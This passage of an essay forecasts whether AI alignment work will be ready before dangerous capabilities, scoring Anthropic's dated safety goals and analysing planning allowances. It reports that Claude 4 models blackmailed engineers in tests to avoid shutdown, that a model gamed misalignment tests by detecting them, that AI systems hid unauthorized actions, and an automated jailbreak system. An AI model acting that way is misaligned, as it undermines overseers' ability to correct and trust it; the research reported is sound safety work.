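Teams should also correct for delay and irreversibility in different ways. A team that expects to run late should plan for a later date, but if it can't try again after a failure, it should lower its estimated chance of success or do more work before the attempt. Adding a year to the schedule then helps only if the extra work finds flaws that would otherwise have been fatal.

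Researchers could gather some evidence on this by recording what share of each new model's serious flaws their existing tests caught before release. A consistently high share would support lc and Marks. It would be weaker evidence about the first AI able to take over, because earlier records would not include flaws that appear only when an AI has that opportunity.

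## How alignment research plans have turned out

Forecasters can check dozens of dated capability predictions against results, but alignment researchers rarely give dates for their plans, and those who do seldom define exactly what would count as finishing. The most detailed record comes from one company and covers less than ten months.

### Anthropic's safety goals

In February 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals cover protecting its models from theft, preventing misuse, aligning the models and advising governments. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*, lists those it has finished, changed or dropped, often with a note of how confident the company was.

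The table lists every dated goal as of 19 October 2026. Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and its constitution is the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Time ratios count from the day Anthropic set the goal. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Result | Time ratio |
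|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | High | Met by 2 Apr | 1.0 |
| Report on data retention | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | High | Met 29 Mar | 0.9 |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | 19 Feb | 1 Jul | Not stated | Met by 8 Jul | 1.1 |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 19 Feb | 1 Oct | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met, retired 19 Oct | None |
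| Red-teaming that matches outside testers | 19 Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 Oct | 0.7 |
| Plan for an extremely secure research environment | 2 Apr | 15 May | Not stated | Moved to 30 Sep, then met | 4.2 |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 2 Apr | 30 Sep | Not stated | Met 30 Sep | 1.0 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | Not stated | Pending | |
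| Monitoring of all critical AI development in the company | Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | Not stated | Pending | |
| Stronger security in many areas | Feb | 1 Jul 2027 | Not stated | Pending, expanded in Oct | |
| Policy proposal on independent evaluators | 19 Oct | 15 Dec | Not stated | Pending | |
| Policy options for the pace of AI development | 19 Oct | 15 Jan 2027 | Not stated | Pending | |

For the six finished goals, the ratio of actual to expected time has a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.5. The mean is also higher than the median for IT budgets, but here the difference comes entirely from one task that Anthropic expected to take six weeks. On average, the six goals finished only nine days late.

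The list of finished goals also makes Anthropic look more punctual than it may turn out to be. A goal due in January 2027 can be on that list in 2026 only if Anthropic finished it early. In February, Anthropic set four goals due in 2027, and it has finished one. Without that goal, the mean ratio is 1.6 and the average delay is 29 days.

Six goals are too few to reveal a fat tail. Among IT projects, 11% cost more than double their estimate. If the same share of such goals took more than twice as long as planned, there would be an even chance of seeing no delay that long among six. Anthropic also set the first goals less than ten months ago, so none of them can be a year late yet.

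Only one of the twelve goals is in the roadmap's alignment category. The others mostly concern security, misuse and policy, so the table is better evidence of how well Anthropic schedules safety work than of how predictable alignment research is.

Anthropic thinks its AIs might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. The broad security goal isn't due until July 2027, so Anthropic could meet that deadline and still reach the goal after its AIs can do this work.

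### An early finish and a postponement

For its red-teaming goal, Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside testers in its bounty programme, which pays people for jailbreaks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal and described it as a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict.

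The company built an automated system and compared it with people who had taken part in its bounties between April and September. Both the system and the participants had to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of the company's biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

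The 24 results come from only eight questions, so they are not independent. The comparison also left out chemical weapons, which the original goal had mentioned. But the margin is large, and Anthropic finished almost three months early.

Like the Human Genome Project, the red-teaming effort reached its goal early. Both had measurable goals and relied on machines that kept improving. Progress in AI can therefore speed up some safety work as well as bring dangerous capabilities closer.

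The postponed goal was a list of the components needed for an extremely secure research environment, with a rough analysis of costs and timing. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic pushed it back four and a half months to put the resources into more general security improvements. That was a choice about priorities, so the 4.2 ratio doesn't show that the task was harder than expected.

At the time of the postponement, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some AI systems in isolated environments soon. The project was late and its planners put off work on physical security, but the prospects for isolation were better than they had expected.

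In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic mistakenly gave the goal's new deadline as 15 September, and it corrected this in late July. Someone scoring the goal by the May version would have called it two weeks late.

### The one goal about alignment

Anthropic's alignment goal was to keep its public constitution up to date and check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It would also assess each important new model, partly by studying the model's internal workings (interpretability). It would probably test these assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

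Anthropic was highly confident about the parts of the assessments that didn't need interpretability, and moderately confident about the interpretability work and the training data checks. In October it reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had planned.

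That shortfall matters because those tests would show how often the assessments miss a misaligned model. A good result means much less if the assessments miss half of such models than if they miss one in a hundred.

The training data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The data may have had few other problems, but Anthropic designed the check to find problems that Claude could detect, so it would probably have missed any that Claude couldn't recognise.

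Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considers which goals are most useful for alignment. It still promises to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new version. But as of October, the alignment section of its roadmap had no goals with target dates, so outsiders can't score Anthropic's next alignment work in the same way.

### Superalignment

OpenAI set a much more ambitious goal in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have such AIs do much of the remaining work.

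Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team after ten months. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The four-year deadline doesn't pass until July 2027, but the team can't meet it and should be listed as a cancelled project. Like a cancelled weapons programme, it has no time ratio. Its failure is also weak evidence about how hard the technical problem is, because the team lost its leaders and its company's support long before the deadline.

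Part of its plan has since worked elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent worked on one kind. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the results to look for a better method.

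The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks, did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

This is a good surprise for anyone who expected human researchers to remain the bottleneck. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can already measure. They contrast these with problems such as supervising an AI whose work people can't reliably judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes might go unnoticed. The Superalignment team needed progress on this second kind of problem.

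### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a more cautious prediction. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

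Citing only one of these dates could make Amodei look either very optimistic or quite patient. Goals and forecasts often differ in this way. A company may set a date that it has less than an even chance of meeting to get people to work faster. Missing such a date wouldn't show that the forecast was biased.

Both dates are unresolved. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before 2027 starts, or more than a year if it means before 2027 ends.

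Much interpretability work remained in 2025. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had probably found 3% at most. In one exercise, researchers planted a fault in a model and asked several teams to find it. More than one team succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

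Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

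The change suggests that complete understanding looked too far off to be useful in time. Anthropic hasn't necessarily missed its goal, though, because a tool can detect most problems without explaining everything in a model.

Some of Lindsey's reasons for the change are bad news. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into finding out why, but explaining an incident afterwards is easier than detecting the problem beforehand.

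### Other promises

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft of its plan for managing AI risks and said it would release a revised version within three months. The revision took about six months, a time ratio of roughly 2, even though a promise to publish a policy should be easier to keep than a promise about research.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, began a new research programme in 2017. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress and said its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. The programme disappointed the people running it, but it had no public deadline, so a tally of missed deadlines would leave out failures like this one.

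### When training carries over

Surprising research results also affect how long alignment will take. Some of the most important concern generalisation, or how far the effects of training carry over to new situations.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would find it a close call whether to trust the values of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person after long reflection, and would probably choose Claude. But Hubinger remains very worried about future models, so this favorable view of current ones doesn't settle how hard the remaining work will be.

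Anthropic had an unpleasant surprise when its Claude 4 models, in tests built around fictional ethical dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for chatbots but was not enough for agents that use software tools.

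They then compared several ways to fix it. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 in three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
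| A similar amount, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. In the training data, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, while in the tests Claude had to act. Yet this training worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

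In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents also lasted through later training.

The same work shows that a good test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

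Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, influenced generalisation in another way, by training models before the usual alignment training on documents about the rules they should follow. Two models given identical alignment training could then learn different values, depending on which rules the documents described. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means examples of good behaviour don't fully determine the values a model learns from them.

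Bad behaviour can carry over to unrelated tasks too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training data said the flawed code was for a security class. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse this kind of damage.

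Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts did not expect the result. It is therefore one of the few findings in the field with good evidence that it was a surprise.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training directly on a test could fail to generalise, and whose better methods could succeed without working everywhere. But Lindsey's statement suggests that those methods had not made generalisation reliable by the end of the year.

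Good training can therefore have effects that are too narrow, and bad training effects that are too wide, which makes it harder to predict what a given piece of training will do. This doesn't mean that alignment will always be harder than researchers expect, because good training sometimes has surprisingly wide effects too.

Counting these findings wouldn't show whether surprises are mostly bad. Researchers are more likely to publish unexpected results than expected ones, and they rarely record what they expected beforehand. If alignment teams recorded their predictions before running experiments, a few years of results would show whether outcomes tend to be better or worse than predicted.

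### No agreed test for finishing

Anyone scoring alignment plans has to rely heavily on the people who made them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that Anthropic can change its goals at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. Its public log of changes makes this easier to check, but the company still decides what counts as success.

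Some of the goals are also hard to fail. After the data retention report, Anthropic had six weeks to either set a new goal or announce that it would not, and it chose the latter. For the goal on the pace of AI development, it will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Such goals are a reasonable way to manage uncertain work, but meeting them is weak evidence that the work went well.

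Finished work can also turn out to be inadequate. Anthropic treated its policy goal as complete once it had published its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which set out what governments should do in the near term. Three months later, the company said policymakers might also need to address the speed of AI development, which was not a focus of the framework.

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, had similar problems. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some private material and found that the report did not adequately support this claim, although the claim could still be true.

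The company later corrected another part of the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read, but the company said the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems of this kind it didn't know about.

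Alignment researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI is aligned, whereas capability forecasters can agree on whether an AI has reached a given score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although researchers can measure many particular failures.

Even a perfect score on a misalignment test may mean little. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on Google DeepMind's change of direction, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it could detect when it was being tested.

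Amodei's goal of detecting most problems has the same difficulty, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers could try this with flaws. Suppose one method finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are the same. The second method caught half of the flaws that the first one found, so if the methods are independent, it probably caught about half of all the flaws. The estimated total is then

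20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together, the methods found 25 different flaws, or 83% of the estimated total of 30. But if the model had another 30 flaws that appeared only when it detected no signs of testing, both methods would miss them. The estimate would still be 30, but the real total would be 60, and the researchers would have found only 42% of the flaws.

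## How allowances change the two forecasts

A planner who knows that projects run late still has to decide how much time to add. Reference class forecasting sets that amount using the errors in estimates for similar past projects. The planner needs to know how far those estimates missed, but not what will go wrong this time. The method grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on human judgement, and in 2003 Britain became the first country to require it for large public projects. The American Planning Association endorsed it two years later, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

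### From past projects to an uplift

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) sets out the method for British transport planners. The planner first chooses a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one. The planner then calculates each project's overrun ratio and sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. The funder decides how large a risk of overrunning is acceptable. If that risk is 20%, the uplift is the overrun that only 20% of the past projects exceeded.

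Suppose ten past projects had time ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of being late needs an allowance that would have covered eight of the ten, so the ratio to use is 1.6. This adds 60% to the estimate, so ten months becomes 16. A planner who accepts a 50% risk can add about 25%.

Flyvbjerg gives the example of a road with an estimated cost of £100 million. The 2004 uplifts for roads were 15% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance, so the budget would be £115 million or £132 million.

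In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) recalculated the uplifts from a much larger set of projects and added uplifts for time. The table gives the figures for projects at the final business case, when the government decides whether to build.

| Project type | Cost, 50% chance | Cost, 80% chance | Time, 50% chance | Time, 80% chance |
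|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19% | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 16% | 47% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 62% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 13% | 84% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 0% | 50% | 0% | 58% |

A planner who accepts even odds of finishing on time would add nothing to an IT schedule, while one who wants to be 80% sure would lengthen it by more than half. The uplift therefore depends at least as much on the risk the planner accepts as on the type of project.

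Flyvbjerg thought the 50% figure suited a funder with many projects, because savings on some could pay for overruns on others. The government's peer reviewers, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, disagreed. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), they point out that such a funder needs the mean overrun, which is 30% for rail, rather than the median, which is 19%. For 100 rail projects estimated at £10 million each, the median uplift gives a reserve of £190 million, but the expected overrun is £300 million.

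Even that mean is probably too low, because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. De Reyck and colleagues object that extreme results are an important part of the risk.

Alignment researchers' plans are usually less developed than a final business case, and the 2020 update also gives uplifts for early plans. At the first outline stage, the 80% uplift for road costs is 108% instead of 47%, while the median stays at 16%. These early figures deserve less trust. The 80% cost uplift rises by exactly 61 percentage points for six of the seven project types, and the 80% time uplift rises by exactly 12 points for all six types with one. Data from real projects would hardly be so uniform, so Oxford Global Projects probably applied one common adjustment across types.

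### Whether uplifts work

The best evidence comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with a Treasury review of 50 earlier public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The British budgets were supposed to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. Park also studied 68 American transport projects whose planners did not use the method. Their budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them.

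The American shortfall is too large to plausibly be bad luck. If the budgets had offered a 70% chance, a result this poor would occur about 0.2% of the time. The British figure is consistent with a true rate of 50%, since 39 fair coin tosses give at least 24 heads about 10% of the time. British planners therefore seem to have taken on roughly the risk they intended.

The fall from 38% to 5% overstates the improvement, because Park measured overruns from budgets that already included the allowance. If a project costs £138 million and its budget rises from £100 million to £130 million, the overrun falls from 38% to 6% even though the project costs the same. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects and those so slow that they were unfinished in 2019. Extreme overruns still occurred, including one British project that went 176% over its budget.

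A more accurate budget is still useful. Park's results also bear on an old disagreement over whether the method can correct estimates that planners have deliberately set too low. Flyvbjerg doubted that it could do much where politics was the main cause of the error. Kahneman told Park that it could if an independent agency did the checking, because the correction comes from past results rather than from the planner. The results support Kahneman's view, though they can't distinguish dishonest estimates from hopeful ones.

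Other tests apply the method to projects that have already finished, using only data from before each one. Oxford Global Projects reviews a study of 56 construction projects in which the method beat two standard forecasting methods, and did best when the reference class came from the same company. A study of 65 small chemical projects was less favourable, concluding that the method suits only large projects that are similar to each other. De Reyck and colleagues wanted a similar test of the British uplifts, using one set of projects to calculate them and another to check them.

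The approach may also help people who forecast events rather than budgets. Among 399 political forecasters, those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, and their use of comparison classes and base rates contributed most to their accuracy.

### Disputes over the class, and other ways to go wrong

Two careful planners can choose different reference classes and get very different answers. For example, a British team planning a four-year IT project could use 1,318 projects from around the world or 36 from Britain.

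| Reference class | Date for a 50% chance | Date for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects worldwide | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| British IT projects | 6.0 years | 9.6 years |

The British class has 36 projects, which is enough under Oxford Global Projects' rule of at least 20. De Reyck and colleagues also prefer British projects where there are enough of them, because countries define budgets differently at each stage. But those 36 may include a few unusually bad ones. After analysing nine British offshore wind farms, researchers recommended adding 15% to a new one's budget. In a later analysis of ten, the recommendation was 35–40%, although it may have been set for a higher chance of success.

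An alignment team has a harder time choosing a reference class, because even its best-documented comparisons are with different kinds of work. Anthropic's six finished safety goals would be the most similar class, but Flyvbjerg asks for at least ten projects, and most of those goals did not concern alignment. Weapons programmes are a larger class and typically took 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as planned. The calculations below use 1.5, the top of that range, because much alignment research is more novel than most weapons. This figure is a judgement rather than a measured uplift.

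An allowance can also count the same delay twice if the forecast already includes a margin for it. British transport uplifts apply to a base cost that excludes contingency. The Department for Transport explains in a note on rail projects that an optimism bias of 20% doesn't mean planners underestimated costs by 20%, because they may also have set aside a contingency.

Suppose a road has a base cost of £100 million, and a detailed risk analysis raises the expected cost to £118 million. In 2021, the department's uplift for a road at the final business case was 3%, which planners added to the result of the risk analysis. That gives about £122 million, the same as adding the average overrun of 22% to the base cost. A planner who instead adds 22% to the £118 million counts some risks twice and gets £144 million. An alignment team makes the same mistake if it allows time for failed experiments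 in its plan and then multiplies the total time by an overrun ratio that also reflects failed experiments.

Finally, people tend to use whatever allowance they get. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that the uplifts would give some projects more money than they needed and so weaken the incentive to control costs. Planners may also lower their first estimates because they expect someone else to raise them. Flyvbjerg recommended making local sponsors pay part of any overrun and having independent experts check the estimates. A simple precaution for a research team is to leave the allowance out of its own schedule. The team can aim to finish in four years while whoever decides on deployment allows six.

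### Adding the allowance to one date or both

An uplift gives a better date for a single project, but the people preparing safeguards need to know whether alignment work will be ready before the dangerous capability it is meant for. In an invented example, the times until the two are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 4 years and a standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm. The alignment work then has a 50% chance of being ready first.

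Let m_C and m_A be the medians for capability and alignment, σ_C and σ_A their log standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between the logarithms of the two dates. Alignment comes first if the logarithm of its date is smaller. The difference between the two logarithms follows a bell curve, so the chance is

P(alignment first) = Φ( ln(m_C / m_A) / √(σ_C² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Cσ_A) ).

Multiplying the alignment median by 1.5 raises it to 6 years, while the capability median stays at 4. The top of the fraction is then ln(4/6), or −0.405, and the bottom is √0.5, or 0.707. The fraction is therefore −0.573, and Φ(−0.573) is 28%.

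| Alignment median | Capability median | Alignment first, if independent | Alignment first, with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 4 years | 38% | 33% |
| 6 years | 4 years | 28% | 21% |
| 8 years | 4 years | 16% | 8% |
| 6 years | 6 years | 50% | 50% |
| 6 years | 3 years | 16% | 8% |

Multiplying both medians by 1.5 brings the chance back to 50%, because only the ratio between them matters. Someone who multiplies every AI forecast by the same allowance for delay therefore gets later dates but the same odds. Choosing which forecast to correct matters more than choosing between factors of 1.25 and 1.5.

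In the last row, alignment takes longer than expected and capability arrives sooner. This would fit the track record of people who, in early 2025, took their alignment dates from research teams and their capability dates from outside forecasters. It is a poor guide for people who use more recent capability forecasts, because many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier.

If alignment has the later median date, correlation between the two dates lowers its chance of coming first. If the dates are independent, alignment can still come first when its researchers are lucky and capability developers are not. If a shared cause such as a chip shortage moves both dates together, alignment tends to stay behind. The effect reverses if alignment has the earlier median. With medians of 4 years for alignment and 6 for capability, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that alignment comes first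 from 72% to 79%.

These figures assume that the alignment work eventually succeeds. The weapons data suggested that at most about 18% of programmes never deliver. If the alignment work has an 18% chance of never succeeding, the 28% falls to 23%.

### A longer tail is not the same as a later date

When people say that alignment could take far longer than planned, they sometimes mean that the forecast's median should be later and sometimes only that its tail should be longer. These two changes have very different effects on the odds that alignment is solved in time.

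If both medians are again 4 years and alignment's log standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the mean alignment date moves from 4.5 to 6.6 years, but the chance that alignment comes first stays at 50%. The wider distribution adds very late dates, which raise the mean a lot, but it also adds some very early ones.

Most people who worry about delays in alignment have no reason to add earlier dates to their forecasts. If they widen only the late half of the distribution, the chance that alignment comes first falls from 50% to 45%. Moving the median from 4 years to 6 lowers that chance by 22 points. Widening the late half has a much smaller effect because most of the added delay falls in cases where alignment was already going to be late.

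However, the longer tail makes late alignment much later. When alignment misses the capability date, it does so by an average of 2.5 years if both spreads are 0.5, and by an average of 7 years if alignment's spread is raised to 1.0. A company or government might hold back a dangerous system for 2.5 years, but would find 7 much harder.

A forecaster who cares only about the odds of being in time should therefore focus on the median, but planning for being late also requires a good estimate of the tail.

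### If AIs do the research

AI already does some of the research on both AI progress and alignment, so neither date depends only on how fast people work. If AI makes both kinds of research twice as fast from now on, the median falls from 6 years to 3 for alignment and from 4 years to 2 for AI progress. The gap between the medians shrinks from two years to one, but the chance that alignment comes first is still 28%.

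The odds change if AI speeds up capability and alignment research unequally. If AI halves the capability median and cuts the alignment median by a third, the medians become 2 and 4 years, and the chance that alignment comes first falls to 16%. If AI instead cuts the capability median by a third and halves the alignment median, they become about 2.7 and 3 years, and the chance rises to 43%.

METR's study of Anthropic and Chen and colleagues' tests of AI agents provide evidence of faster progress in both capabilities and alignment research. Both results come mostly from work that a computer can score. Capability research has plenty of such work, while some of the most important alignment problems involve AIs whose output people can't reliably judge. This is a reason to expect capabilities to gain more, though it doesn't show how much more. Lifland describes the companies' plans for using AI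 to speed up safety research as "nebulous".

The timing of the speed-up also matters, because AI can only shorten work that is still to be done. Suppose the capability would take four years and alignment six at today's pace, and that after two years AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast. The capability then arrives after two years and eight months, and alignment eight months later. Alignment had twice as much work left when the speed-up began, so it would have to go at six times today's pace to arrive at the same time.

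### What six weeks of delay buys

Besides speeding up alignment, people can slow down capabilities. For example, Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January 2027, though no incident prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the general aim as slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

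The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reports this estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so its staff and AIs can keep improving the methods they will use in January.

In the two-date example, this changes the odds only a little. With medians of 6 years for alignment and 4 for capability, alignment has a 28% chance of coming first. The table shows the effect of adding a fixed delay to the capability date while alignment work continues as before.

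| Delay to the dangerous capability | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 28.3% |
| 2–3 days | 28.4% |
| 6 weeks | 29.5% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 51% |

Even if the capability date slipped by the full six weeks, the chance would rise by only about one percentage point. A delay at Anthropic alone would not change the date if another company reached the capability first, which is the first-to-finish problem described earlier.

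The delay could do more good through the alignment and security work it allows. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If such efforts across the field cut the median forecast for alignment by a tenth, from 6 years to 5.4, the chance of being in time would rise from 28% to 34%, about half the benefit of a full year's delay.

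Waiting periods add more time because they apply to every new model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the effect. In the longer case, the rule applies to every improvement from January 2027, and in the shorter case it applies throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress.

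| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly behind the one on hold.

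Amodei argued in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". In the example, one to two extra years do make a large difference, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would gain less. The estimates of a few days or months all depend on one group's model of AI research, so they aren't independent. But they are consistent with the more general point that pausing one step of a process delays the result only if the rest of the process has to wait for it.

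Extra time would help more if AI had sped up alignment research. If both kinds of research are twice as fast, the medians are 3 years for alignment and 2 years for capabilities, and a one-year delay raises the chance that alignment is ready in time from 28% to 51%. Without the speedup, the same delay raises it to 39%. The larger gain depends on researchers being able to use AI on alignment while holding back its use on capabilities.

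### When being late costs more than being early

A safety planner loses much more if safeguards are late than if they are early. Early safeguards may waste money or need changes when the real systems arrive, but late ones may be useless. The planner should therefore prepare for a date earlier than the median forecast.

Suppose each year that safeguards wait for the capability costs a, and each year that the capability waits for safeguards costs b. The planner can keep the expected cost as low as possible by choosing the readiness date t for which

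P(capability arrives by t) = a / (a + b).

If a year of being late is as bad as a year of being early, t is the median, which is 4 years in the example. If it is four times as bad, t is the 20th percentile, or 2.6 years. If it is 19 times as bad, t is the 5th percentile, or 1.8 years.

The same reasoning applies in the other direction to how long alignment work will take. A developer that intends to wait for alignment and wants to be 80% sure it has allowed enough time should plan for the 80th percentile, which is 9.1 years with the 1.5 factor.

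| | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2.6 years | 4.0 years | 6.1 years |
| Alignment, with the 1.5 factor | 3.9 years | 6.0 years | 9.1 years |

A cautious planner therefore assumes that the capability will arrive in 2.6 years and the alignment work will take 9.1, a gap of six and a half years, even though the medians are only two years apart. The planner uses this gap to test the plan, not as a forecast. If the dates are independent, there is only a 4% chance that the capability arrives within 2.6 years and the alignment work takes longer than 9.1. Anyone who reports the cautious dates as expected dates hides an allowance in the forecast, and a reader who adds another will count the caution twice.

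The test is useful because it shows when the main plan is unlikely to be ready in time. In the example, the full alignment work has only about a 5% chance of being ready within 2.6 years, and working harder on the six-year plan is unlikely to be enough. The planner therefore needs a less ambitious plan for an early arrival, such as monitoring that already works or an agreement on when to stop training.

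The formula assumes that each extra year of lateness does the same harm. If one failure could be permanent, b becomes so large that no date seems early enough, and the formula no longer helps. It then makes more sense to decide what must be true before anyone builds or uses the dangerous system, and to set the date by that condition.

### Preparing for a wide range of dates

Planning for early dates can go too far. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines for AI rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree widely, and Ord thinks that anyone with a narrow range gives too little weight to the chance that some of them understand the question better.

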